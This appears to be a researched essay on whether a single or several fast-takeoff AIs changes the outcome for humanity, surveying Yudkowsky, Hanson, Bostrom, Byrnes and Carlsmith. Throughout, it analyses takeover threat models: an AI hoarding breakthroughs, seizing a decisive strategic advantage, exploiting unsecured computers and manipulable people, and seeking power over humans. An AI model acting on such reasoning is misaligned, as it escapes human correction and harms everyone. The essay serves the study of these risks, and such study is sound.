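# One fast-takeoff AI or several at once: how much the number matters to the outcome of advanced AI

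## What the question asks and where it came from

AI systems that can improve AI systems may go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One AI might do this well ahead of the rest, or several might do it at about the same time. Writers on the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much the number matters to humanity's future. Suppose one laboratory's AI outruns all others in a month, and by the end of that month no company or government can stop it from pursuing its goals. Now suppose five laboratories' AIs advance that far in the same month and finish roughly level. Some writers think the second case is much safer than the first, and some think it is much more dangerous. Others think the two are nearly the same for humans, because the outcome depends on whether any of the AIs shares human goals.

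### The terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year. Those who expect a fast one usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such work could design better machines than humans can, and the process could repeat.

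Whether an AI's self-improvement runs away depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) using k, a quantity from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The first man-made pile, at Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrive late; a k of 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. For AI, k stands for the return on thinking used to improve thinking, and the pace depends on both the size of that return and how soon it comes. Yudkowsky raised the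 question of k both for a single AI and for a worldwide population of AIs.

In the single-AI picture, one AI system, or one project's systems acting as a unit, gets so far ahead that it alone shapes the future. In the several-AI picture, AIs of comparable power with different makers or goals take off at about the same time. Many writers call these outcomes unipolar and multipolar.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the term singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom later used the term decisive strategic advantage for a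 lead large enough to allow complete control of the world. Whoever has such a lead could form a singleton.

An AI is aligned if its goals include what humans value, well enough that humans benefit when it succeeds. An AI with non-human-like values has final goals that leave out most of what humans care about, but it need not be hostile. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book of Yudkowsky's long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, includes his example of an AI that learns to value happiness from pictures of smiling people and then turns the galaxy into tiny molecular smiles. The example illustrates the fragility of value, the thesis that a future optimized for values that miss one important part of human values would lose most of its worth. Yudkowsky compares this to dialing a telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect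 the caller to someone nine-tenths similar to the person they wanted.

### Speed, number and values

Discussions of takeoff often conflate its speed, the number of AIs involved and the values those AIs have. Each can vary while the other two stay fixed.

A fast takeoff can have many participants. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson described an economy of emulations, computer models of scanned human brains, that run twenty times faster than the originals. If no team can run them more cheaply than the others, the whole economy speeds up and no team pulls ahead. A takeoff with one participant also need not be very fast. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would hold even if the takeoff took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult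 but hardly unheard of.

The AIs' values can also vary regardless of how many AIs there are. If five AIs take off together, all five might be aligned, or two, or none. Yudkowsky argues that whether it is good or bad for an AI to gain great power depends strictly on its goals, and he declines to label either a one-AI or a many-AI takeoff as the good one. Bostrom likewise allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

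Still, the three are not independent. A member of the 2011 audience asked whether one AI is more likely to pull ahead if AI takes less time to go from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times human effectiveness. Yudkowsky agreed, and so did Hanson, provided that all other speeds stay the same, because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. The important quantity is therefore the lead time (how long the second project takes to reach the point the first has reached) relative to the length of the takeoff. A one-month lead is enormous if the takeoff lasts a week but slight if it lasts ten years. The number of AIs may also be linked to their values. AIs built in similar ways may turn out aligned or misaligned together (correlated alignment), in which case five AIs provide much less than five separate chances of a good one.

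The number of AIs can also change during takeoff, so people who argue about "one or several" are sometimes talking about different times. Five AIs may become one, because one defeats the others or because they merge. The reverse can happen if one organization releases several AIs for different purposes and they come into conflict. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he points to the long historical movement from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. His forecast is about the end state, so it is compatible with any number of AIs at the start.

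### What counts as one AI

If a company runs a thousand copies of a model, all with the same goal and all able to read one another's data, it is hard to say whether they are a thousand AIs or one AI with a thousand parts. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, treats the difference as a matter of degree. Such a group may have a superhuman ability to coordinate even if no member is superintelligent, since its members put the group's interest above their own, if they have any. The line between one and many is sharper where each AI has developed its own network of concepts, because it then cannot take in another's knowledge directly and has to work through it in its own way.

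Rivals with different goals may also come to act as one. Bostrom describes how a self-enforcing moral code could bring this about. Its followers must favor others who follow it, so once enough agents do so and can monitor one another well enough, the rest benefit from joining. If the code is strict enough to coordinate the whole world, it amounts to a singleton. Yudkowsky suggests that computer-based minds might reach such arrangements by knowing each other's source code, an assurance humans cannot give. He also uses "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

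A singleton can contain many independent agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. The single-AI and several-AI scenarios differ in the number of independent decision-makers at the top, which often doesn't match the number of machines or companies.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The question took its present form in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to keep improving them and shares the results with no one until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He then turned to a real case, that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer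 tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not displace anyone. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where Engelbart's team had not.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's word for roughly what others call aligned. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

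One exchange from the first week bears directly on the question of how many AIs there are. In a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others, such as how readily information leaks, how many standards competitors share, and whether quality depends on a few large choices or many small ones. He argued that anyone who feared one competitor would dominate, and therefore had to worry about its friendliness, should promote the factors that keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky objected that friendliness, as he used the word, concerns an AI's final values and behavior, so a mind more powerful than all others could be entirely friendly if its values and behavior were right. He said the post was really about local versus global takeoff. After Hanson reworded his sentence about friendliness, Yudkowsky accepted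 every factor on the list as affecting how much, and how soon, one needs to worry about friendliness.

By December Yudkowsky supposed, for argument's sake, a whole community of AIs that traded improvements with one another, and wrote that even then the humans were "not out of the woods". That claim got little attention when he debated Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson said they disagreed about how local the change would be at its start, and that worldwide growth could be very quick. Before the debate 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more were undecided. Hanson thought the result showed little,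 since contrarians usually win such debates. In closing, Yudkowsky raised a point they had not discussed, that even a takeoff spread across the world would leave those with biological brains behind.

According to the chronology on the discussion forum LessWrong, the posts and the transcript came out as a book in 2013, and Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014.

### The two extreme scenarios of 2013

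In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compared two opposite scenarios through a puzzle about nations. If knowledge breeds more knowledge, the leading country should keep moving further ahead, but it doesn't, because poorer countries import its discoveries cheaply. Human ancestors did keep moving further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic innovations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Much therefore depends on whether improvements spread from one AI to another.

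| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So diverse that AIs can hardly trade what they have learned or how they have improved | Similar enough that AIs freely trade learned content, code and algorithms |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little of their research | Selling an innovation to many AIs pays far better than using it alone, so few stay secret |
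| Projects | Relatively few | Very many |
| Source of improvement | One project finds a basic algorithmic advance that lifts its AI past k = 1, and the others lack it | Nearly all the improvement in any one AI comes from the world economy of AIs or from published research |
| Growth in size | The AI spreads over more and more hardware and remains one unit with coherent goals | A large AI lacks the internal bandwidth to stay whole and splits into parts with local goals |
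| Leads | A late spike in ability turns a lead of seven days into a technological gulf | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge, and leaders do not eliminate or absorb them |
| End state | The leader can shut down or restrict any competitor: a singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky points out that the conditions in a column need not occur together. For instance, a few secretive laboratories whose AIs have nearly the same design would fit neither column. But he thinks one variable, the returns on self-improvement, can override most of the others. If a simple trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in that time. Very high returns would therefore produce a single winner almost regardless of the other conditions. The exception would be a law that large minds must split into conflicting parts, which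 he doubts.

He leaned toward the local scenario, mostly because he expected returns to be that high. But open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and this persuaded him that the global scenario was conceivable. He also allowed that the two scenarios might be close enough in likelihood for policy to decide between them. He added that the global scenario need not include humans, who would tend to be left out unless some of the AIs wanted to help them for its own sake.

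Later writers have drawn four conclusions about what the number of AIs means for humans. The first is that a single AI will win and decide the outcome, so nearly everything depends on its values. The second is that several AIs with non-human-like values would leave out human values just as one would. The third is that several AIs give humans a better chance, because rivals can hold one another in check and at least one may be aligned. The fourth is that several AIs bring dangers of their own, including careless races to be first and conflicts in which humans are bystanders.

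## The view that one winner decides the outcome

Some writers expect a single AI to settle humanity's future. They argue that a short lead in a fast takeoff would grow into enough power to control the world, that the leading AI would take control, and that its values would shape everything afterwards. Yudkowsky argued for the first step in 2008 and 2013, and Bostrom argued for the second in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

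### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The first step depends on k, the return on thinking used to improve thinking. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to another one k times as large. If k is 0.9, the improvements shrink, and their total never exceeds ten times the first. If k is 1.1, the improvement fifty steps later is about 117 times the first, and the total has no limit. As in the uranium pile, a small difference in k can determine whether an AI gets somewhat better or runs away.

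Yudkowsky sketched three possible worlds. In the first, k is well below 1. Progress grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, so self-improvement soon levels off, and millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In the second, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy now. AIs speed up growth gradually, and each contributes only a tiny part of the progress. In the third, k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on many more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

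Yudkowsky expects high returns partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence were not becoming drastically harder to find. He adds that farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI can apply its discoveries directly to its own design. He recognizes that the evidence from evolution is indirect, because what is hard for natural selection may be easy for engineers.

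Self-improvement can also stall. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* gave the example of an AI that learns to speed up the loops in computer programs. It can speed up its own code this way, but that may be all it can do. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point about compilers that optimize their own code. A runaway therefore requires improvements that keep making new ones possible. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a world of several AIs is more likely, partly because of less-than-proportional returns to intelligence and physical limits on hardware.

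Yudkowsky gave a rough argument about speed in another 2008 post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered this range narrow compared with the range of computation a takeoff might need, so he argued that a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. If it lasted more than a century, a faster AI would overtake the slow one. He called this version of the argument naive, and it counts only computing steps, leaving out time for experiments or construction. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that a sudden takeoff was possible as if this proved it was inevitable.

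### How a short lead could become a gulf

High returns would let one AI take control of the world only if its rivals could not keep up, and secrecy would make keeping up harder. Yudkowsky compares the leading projects to hedge funds, which keep their methods secret, and to the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions. Readers of his 2008 post disagreed about how long a project could keep its work secret. One asked what it would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the programmers changed the AI's goals. Others answered that Apple and the hedge funds keep secrets fairly well, and that Google had leaked a great deal but, as far as they knew, not its source code.

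Bostrom adds that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, since its parts need not have interests of their own. But this helps only once the AI does most of the project's work, because until then the people running the project can leak its secrets. Wu (2022) also points out, in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that a rival who makes the same discovery independently doesn't need a leak.

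Even a rival that learns what the leader has done may be unable to use it, because an improvement to one AI design is useless to a sufficiently different one. Bostrom compares the rival to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered from the wind when close behind the leader but not when far behind. He thinks a rival might take many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. In the online reading group for which Katja Grace (2014) wrote *Superintelligence 7*, a participant asked why a rival with the leader's code could not just run it. Another suggested that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, or that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. These delays seem short, so Bostrom's point is more convincing for a rival that can only watch the leader than for one that has stolen a finished system.

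The last part of the mechanism is a surge in ability late in the takeoff. Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the AI supplies more than everyone else combined. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and each doubling comes sooner than the last if recalcitrance falls as ability rises. In one of his examples, ability doubles in 18 months before the crossover and in 7.5 months after it, and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover.

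When AIs improve faster, the same lead in time produces a larger gap in ability. Suppose two AIs follow the same growth curve, one seven days behind the other, and ability doubles every d days. The leader's ability is then 2^(7/d) times the follower's. If ability doubles once a year (d = 365), the factor is about 1.01, which hardly anyone would notice. If it doubles every week, the factor is 2, and if it doubles every day, the factor is 128.

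The illustration assumes that both AIs grow equally fast, that neither copies or sabotages the other, and that growth does not slow down. Small departures from these assumptions can change the result a lot. If the leader's ability doubles every day and the follower's every 1.1 days, the follower falls behind by another factor of about 6.6 in thirty days. If the follower's ability doubles every 0.9 days, it closes the whole 128-fold gap in 63 days, unless the leader stops it first. Wu suggests that the leader might hit a bottleneck and progress very slowly while others catch up. If both AIs reach the same ceiling, the follower gets there a week later and the lead disappears. An AI that is 128 times as able on some scale also may not be 128 times as powerful.

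Yudkowsky also expected the surge to come from new technology. In his scenario, an AI that understood proteins well enough could email DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours. It could then use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, and later much faster processors. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made predicting protein structures routine, and no such surge has followed, though designing a molecular factory is a much harder problem.

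A takeoff doesn't have to be very fast for a lead to widen like this. Bostrom describes one that takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project six months ahead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom also examined six military and space technologies of the twentieth century and found gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union of about one month to five years. With gaps like these, a takeoff lasting days or weeks would almost certainly end before a second one began. The gaps between AI projects may be smaller, and Millidge counts narrow leads among the reasons to expect several AIs.

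The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the leader must outdo the whole world, not just the runner-up. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, he estimated that to do that, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, which he thought unlikely. If ability translated directly into productivity, a seven-day lead would produce that gain only if ability doubled about every thirteen hours. By the same arithmetic, a team spending 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain, so the objection weakens as budgets grow.

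One participant replied that the team could overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even after a thousandfold gain, a billion-dollar team would be smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent.

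### Why the leader would not sell its discovery

Inventors usually gain more by selling an invention than by keeping it. Yudkowsky's example is the novelist Stephen King, who sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers and uses the money to buy other people's books. Grace similarly argues that the inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of taking power. If AIs also sell their improvements, the improvements will spread and no leader will get far ahead.

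Yudkowsky's limiting case, a trick that leads to superintelligence in five seconds, reverses the calculation. He says even he finds it too extreme to be plausible, but it isolates the effect of speed. In a footnote, he imagines that another AI offers a billion dollars for the trick one second after its discovery. Whatever its goals, a rational AI would refuse if the buyer's goals were different, because by staying silent for the remaining seconds it could exploit the trick fully and keep a larger share of the universe than any payment could buy.

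This reasoning gets weaker the longer the trick takes to exploit. If it took two years, an AI that hoarded the trick would go without two years of income that could have bought more computers, and a rival might find the trick in the meantime. Grace doubts that projects will face a finely balanced choice between selling and hoarding. She expects one option to be obviously better in the situation that arises, but thinks we do not yet know which.

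### Whether the leader would take control

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might still leave others alone. Bostrom compares such an AI to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom lists considerations that can hold people back in such a position, but argues that they might restrain an AI much less.

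| What can restrain people | Why it might not restrain an AI |
|---|---|
| Extra resources are worth less and less to them. A state will not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. | Its goals may make each further unit of resources as valuable as the last. |
| They follow rules against certain acts, or stop when they have enough. | It may choose whatever action best serves its goals. |
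| They cannot foresee the result. Successful revolutions often disappoint those who started them. | It may understand the situation better. |
| They fear each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them may then exclude the other twenty-five. | A single unified AI has no factions. |
| Conquest is costly, above all by nuclear war. | With enough technological superiority, it could disarm everyone without killing anyone, or persuade them to disarm. |

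He concludes, in Grace's summary, that an AI in this position is more likely than people would be to use its lead to form a singleton.

Wu accepts that these restraints would be weaker for an AI but objects that it still might not seek control. If an AI has several goals, the action that best serves them overall may not be taking over the world. But a participant in Grace's reading group argued that an AI could want control without being selfish. If it wants to prevent murder, or the destruction of society, it does better if no one can overrule it, and it could leave most of life alone. An AI with several goals would therefore hold back only if at least one of them counted against taking control, or if the attempt risked more than it could gain.

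A different challenge is that a winning government might behave much as Bostrom expects an AI to. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post about nations competing over AI, calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using it to entrench their influence. If so, a single winner is more likely, but its values could be those of the people in charge.

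Wu also doubts that a breakthrough brings control quickly enough. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and the United States did not rule the world afterwards. During such a delay, rivals only need to find a way to resist, which usually takes less time than finding a way to dominate. The balance between attack and defense therefore affects how many superintelligences will share the future, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine in *The Polarity Problem*.

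Grace's readers cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men, which suggests that a small group can have a decisive advantage. Others attributed much of their success to disease and to the many local people who joined the Spanish. One reader replied that an AI could have human allies too, and might end up in control of all the human factions after a war between them. The conquests are stronger evidence that a small force can win than that it can win through superior technology alone.

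### Why alignment becomes all or nothing

If one AI takes control, whatever values it has at that point are likely to last. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described how this might happen by default. The AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Later it becomes able to guarantee that further changes will not alter its values, which then stay fixed permanently, with no rival left to correct them.

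Yudkowsky concludes that alignment has a sharp threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment could be scored out of 100 and that humans do well only if the winning AI scores at least 90. If the leading project's AI scores 60 and the runner-up's scores 59, humans do badly whichever one wins. Raising the leader's score to 95 would gain nearly everything, while raising it to 61 would not help. Even a perfect score makes no difference if that AI comes second. Yudkowsky therefore wants the leading project to do well enough at alignment, preferably with some margin for error, and sees little reason to want it to be 1 percent better than its nearest rival. How sharp the threshold is depends on how fragile human values are. If an AI with most of the right values would produce most of the good, each extra point would be worth something.

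A careful project may want its AI to prove that each change to itself is safe, which delays some kinds of self-improvement even if the project has better researchers or more computers than its competitors. It therefore needs a large enough lead to stay ahead despite the delay. Yudkowsky thought it might be feasible to give such a project that lead through funding, computers and talented researchers. Which of these mattered most would depend on whether better algorithms or more hardware gave the greater advantage. Millidge notes that, on the single-AI view, the winning AI has to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt.

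Even success would leave a dispute over whose values the AI should have. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to leave out their own preferences and have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, then act on whatever had the most coherent support. Hanson answered that this was still one person's idea of what the AI should love, and that many people would see an attempt to build such an AI as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky thought this was as unfair as calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Hanson's worry is partly about what happens before anyone wins, since people who expect one project to impose its values have a reason to stop it or race it, even if its intentions are good.

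### A local takeoff without self-improvement

Yudkowsky's version relies on AIs that improve AIs. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a single project to surge ahead even without this. He expects superintelligence to come from AI that works on principles like those of the human brain, and does not believe that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He argues that the brain's learning method must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and that it has produced science, computers and rockets with no change of design. No one yet knows how this method works.

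Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI could be trained to human level on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language models of 2022. He also thinks that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate a version that seems irrelevant from a superintelligence, and that this research would take two years at most. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to develop its abilities from scratch, so most of the research would be finished by the time it could do anything that language models could not. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's fraction would be low, and ability could rise sharply with no increase in the effort applied. AI research by the AI itself would only shorten the last part of an already short process.

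Byrnes estimates that once anyone understood the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI. He still expects a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the first superintelligence would find a vast supply of unused opportunities for power, which he calls free energy. These include unsecured computers and people who are easy to manipulate. Weaker AIs might use up some of these opportunities first, but a far more capable AI would find others they had missed. He thinks this would hold even if AI advanced in three or five steps, since at least one step would be big enough for the new AI to overpower everything before it. His conclusion therefore depends on the first AI acting before other groups can repeat its makers' work.

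Several replies questioned whether progress would be that fast. One commenter expected weaker, very expensive versions to come first, perhaps combined with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, the commenter thought, someone with a huge computing cluster would have trained a system that could automate much of AI research. The commenter also estimated from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best humans takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation. Another argued that evolution builds brains out of parts that are each useful on their own, so researchers might have to find twenty separate innovations, each making AI somewhat better. A third pointed out that several alternatives to the standard language model design perform only about as well, which suggests that most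 gains come from scale.

Byrnes replied that early versions might well exist but would attract little attention, since language models would already do everything those versions could. Better language models therefore have opposite effects on his scenario, because a half-finished rival can go unnoticed for longer, but the AIs already in the world will be more capable when it arrives.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and code editors. If they become capable researchers instead, they might find the new kind of AI themselves, and the large laboratories that run them would be well placed to use it first. Byrnes considered this possibility and thought that what happened after the discovery mattered more than who made it. But if several laboratories have such models, more than one may make the discovery at about the same time, and the first would then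 have much less time to act alone.

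## The view that several AIs would leave human values out just the same

Even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, humans may fall behind all of them. Yudkowsky made this point in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008) about his imagined community of AIs that trade improvements.

His 2013 paper filled in the reasons. Together, the two texts support this argument:

1. High intelligence does not bring human values with it. A very capable AI can have almost any final goal.
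2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI whose goals narrowly miss them would still produce little that humans value.
3. If nobody has solved alignment, adding more AIs adds more AIs with non-human-like values.
4. Humans cannot share in the AIs' gains from improving themselves, or in the agreements that AIs make with one another.
5. So a balance of power among the AIs does not protect humans or what they value.

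The claims about intelligence and fragility apply to one AI as much as to fifty. The claim that the number hardly matters depends on the other two premises, that more AIs do not bring better values and that humans have no place in what the AIs do together.

### Power lost to one system or to many

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues for a similar conclusion without relying on a fast takeoff. He makes six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build AIs that never seek power in unintended ways than AIs that do but still look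 attractive to use. Fourth, some of the AIs in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

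The claim about humans losing power concerns the combined effect of all the AI systems, so a thousand AIs that each take a little power count the same as one that takes all of it. Carlsmith allows that humans could lose power either because the AIs are capable enough or because enough of them go wrong. He says he focuses less than some writers on recursive self-improvement and on one actor dominating the world, and he does not think the worry depends on a sudden or concentrated takeoff.

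Adding up the AIs' power helps define what counts as a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because the number of AIs could still affect whether people notice the problem in time or can correct it. Carlsmith's argument also relies less on fragility than Yudkowsky's does. It depends on AIs seeking power over humans because something is wrong with their objectives, and fragility mainly affects how bad the future would be after they succeed.

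### Intelligence without human values

Yudkowsky supports the first premise, often called the orthogonality thesis, by describing how to build a powerful agent with a worthless goal. Suppose a machine can work out how many paperclips would result from any action, and it is connected to motors so that it always takes the action that leads to the most paperclips. If it is very good at working this out, it is a very powerful agent. It would not adopt a better goal on reflection, because it evaluates changes to itself by the number of paperclips they lead to, and it would make fewer if it came to value justice. By the same reasoning, an AI that started with good values would keep them.

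This shows that such an AI is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Carlsmith points out that humans control much of the process that produces AIs, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. This difference weakens the common comparison between humans facing advanced AI and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species.

Yudkowsky later gave a reason this control might fail, which Carlsmith quotes in another essay. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions go wrong, and training can correct it. If its goal fits every case in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere, nothing in the world corrects it. Better training would therefore make AIs agree about physics and chemistry without making them agree about goals, so even fifty AIs might all have goals that differ from each other's and from human goals.

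If the premise is false, and great intelligence does tend to bring human values with it, the number of AIs still matters little, because one AI would be about as safe as fifty.

### How much a near miss would lose

Yudkowsky uses "complexity" to mean that no short computer program could describe what humans value. There is no particular reason why happiness, freedom, growth, beauty and justice should reduce to one another or to anything simpler, so an instruction such as "make humans happy" leaves most of them out. Complexity alone does not make values fragile, though, since a long book is also complex and a few misprints do not ruin it.

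Fragility is the further claim that small errors in an AI's values would make the outcome much worse. Carlsmith repeats some of Yudkowsky's examples. If an AI's values leave out boredom, it might replay one ideal experience forever. If they leave out contact with reality, it might put everyone in a pleasant simulation. If they leave out consciousness, its flourishing civilization might contain nobody who can enjoy it. Carlsmith also cites Grace's objection that these are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong.

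In a simple model, leaving out a value can do far more harm than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose a good future needs both happiness and freedom, and its worth is the resources devoted to one multiplied by the resources devoted to the other. With 100 units of resources, an even split gives the highest worth, 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that leaves out freedom devotes everything to happiness, so the future is worth 100 × 0 = 0. An AI that values both but gives happiness too much weight might split the resources 60 to 40, for a worth of 2,400, or 96 percent of the maximum.

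The more general argument for fragility is that a very powerful optimizer can choose badly by following a slightly wrong measure of value. Suppose the wrong measure and the correct one give the same results for all the options people normally meet. A weak optimizer that follows the wrong measure still chooses well, because it chooses among those options. A superintelligence searches a vastly larger set, most of it unlike anything humans have seen, and there the two measures may differ. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better, on the correct one, than a random arrangement of matter. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and end on opposite sides of the map.

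Carlsmith does not find this conclusive, since someone still has to explain when and why the measures diverge. He also observes that the argument seems to apply between humans. Some of his friends would happily live in a simulation. People who want to maximize happiness and people who only want to minimize suffering agree about most daily matters, but if they were all-powerful, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough. He still thinks many all-powerful humans would produce a far better outcome than a universe full of paperclips. If so, whatever makes small differences between humans tolerable might also make some differences between humans and AIs tolerable.

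The argument also assumes that some AI optimizes without limit, and several AIs might prevent one another from doing that. Whether this helps depends on how they divide power. If each AI controls its own part of the universe, every part is optimized as hard as before, and ten AIs whose values are close but not identical to human ones produce ten worthless regions. If the AIs limit one another everywhere, none reaches its extreme. But an AI that wants paperclips still makes nothing that humans want, even if it gets only nine-tenths of the paperclips it could have had. Restraint therefore helps most when the AIs' values are already close to human ones, because the two sets of values still agree about outcomes that aren't extreme.

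The model of happiness and freedom suggests one case in which the number of AIs would matter a great deal. Suppose one AI cares only about happiness, another cares only about freedom, and a society needs both to be worth anything. If each AI takes half the resources to a separate region, both regions are worth nothing. If they have to share one society and spend 50 units each, they produce the best possible result, although neither wanted it. This works only if the AIs leave out different parts of human values and every part matters to at least one of them. If they all left out freedom, bargaining would not restore it.

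### Hanson's objection that values drift anyway

Hanson doubts that keeping AIs' values close to ours would preserve our values for long, because our descendants' values would change too. In 2008 he described history as a long accumulation of habits, tools and beliefs, which people might pass on to emulated brains and later to other kinds of AI. He expected values to keep changing as this happened, mostly through impersonal competition. Yudkowsky asked him which changes he would regard as a disaster, and what good thing he expected the future to contain if almost nobody in it valued that thing. If the answer was nothing, Yudkowsky said, people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future.

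Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He suggested, for example, that emulated people might be only mildly upset by death if recent copies of them survived. He could see why they would feel that way and did not find it terrible. This is a small change in values, since a person today can follow the reasoning behind it, but small changes can add up. If each generation kept 99 percent of the previous generation's values, a hundred generations would keep about 37 percent and five hundred would keep less than 1 percent.

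Yudkowsky does not require future beings to share our present tastes. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, he allows that a reader might be satisfied with a galaxy of conscious beings living happily in ways no human would understand, even if none of them descended from humans. He argues that even this generous standard is complex and that a paperclip-maximizing AI would not meet it. The two men therefore disagree partly about how far values would drift and partly about whether competition would preserve anything worth having.

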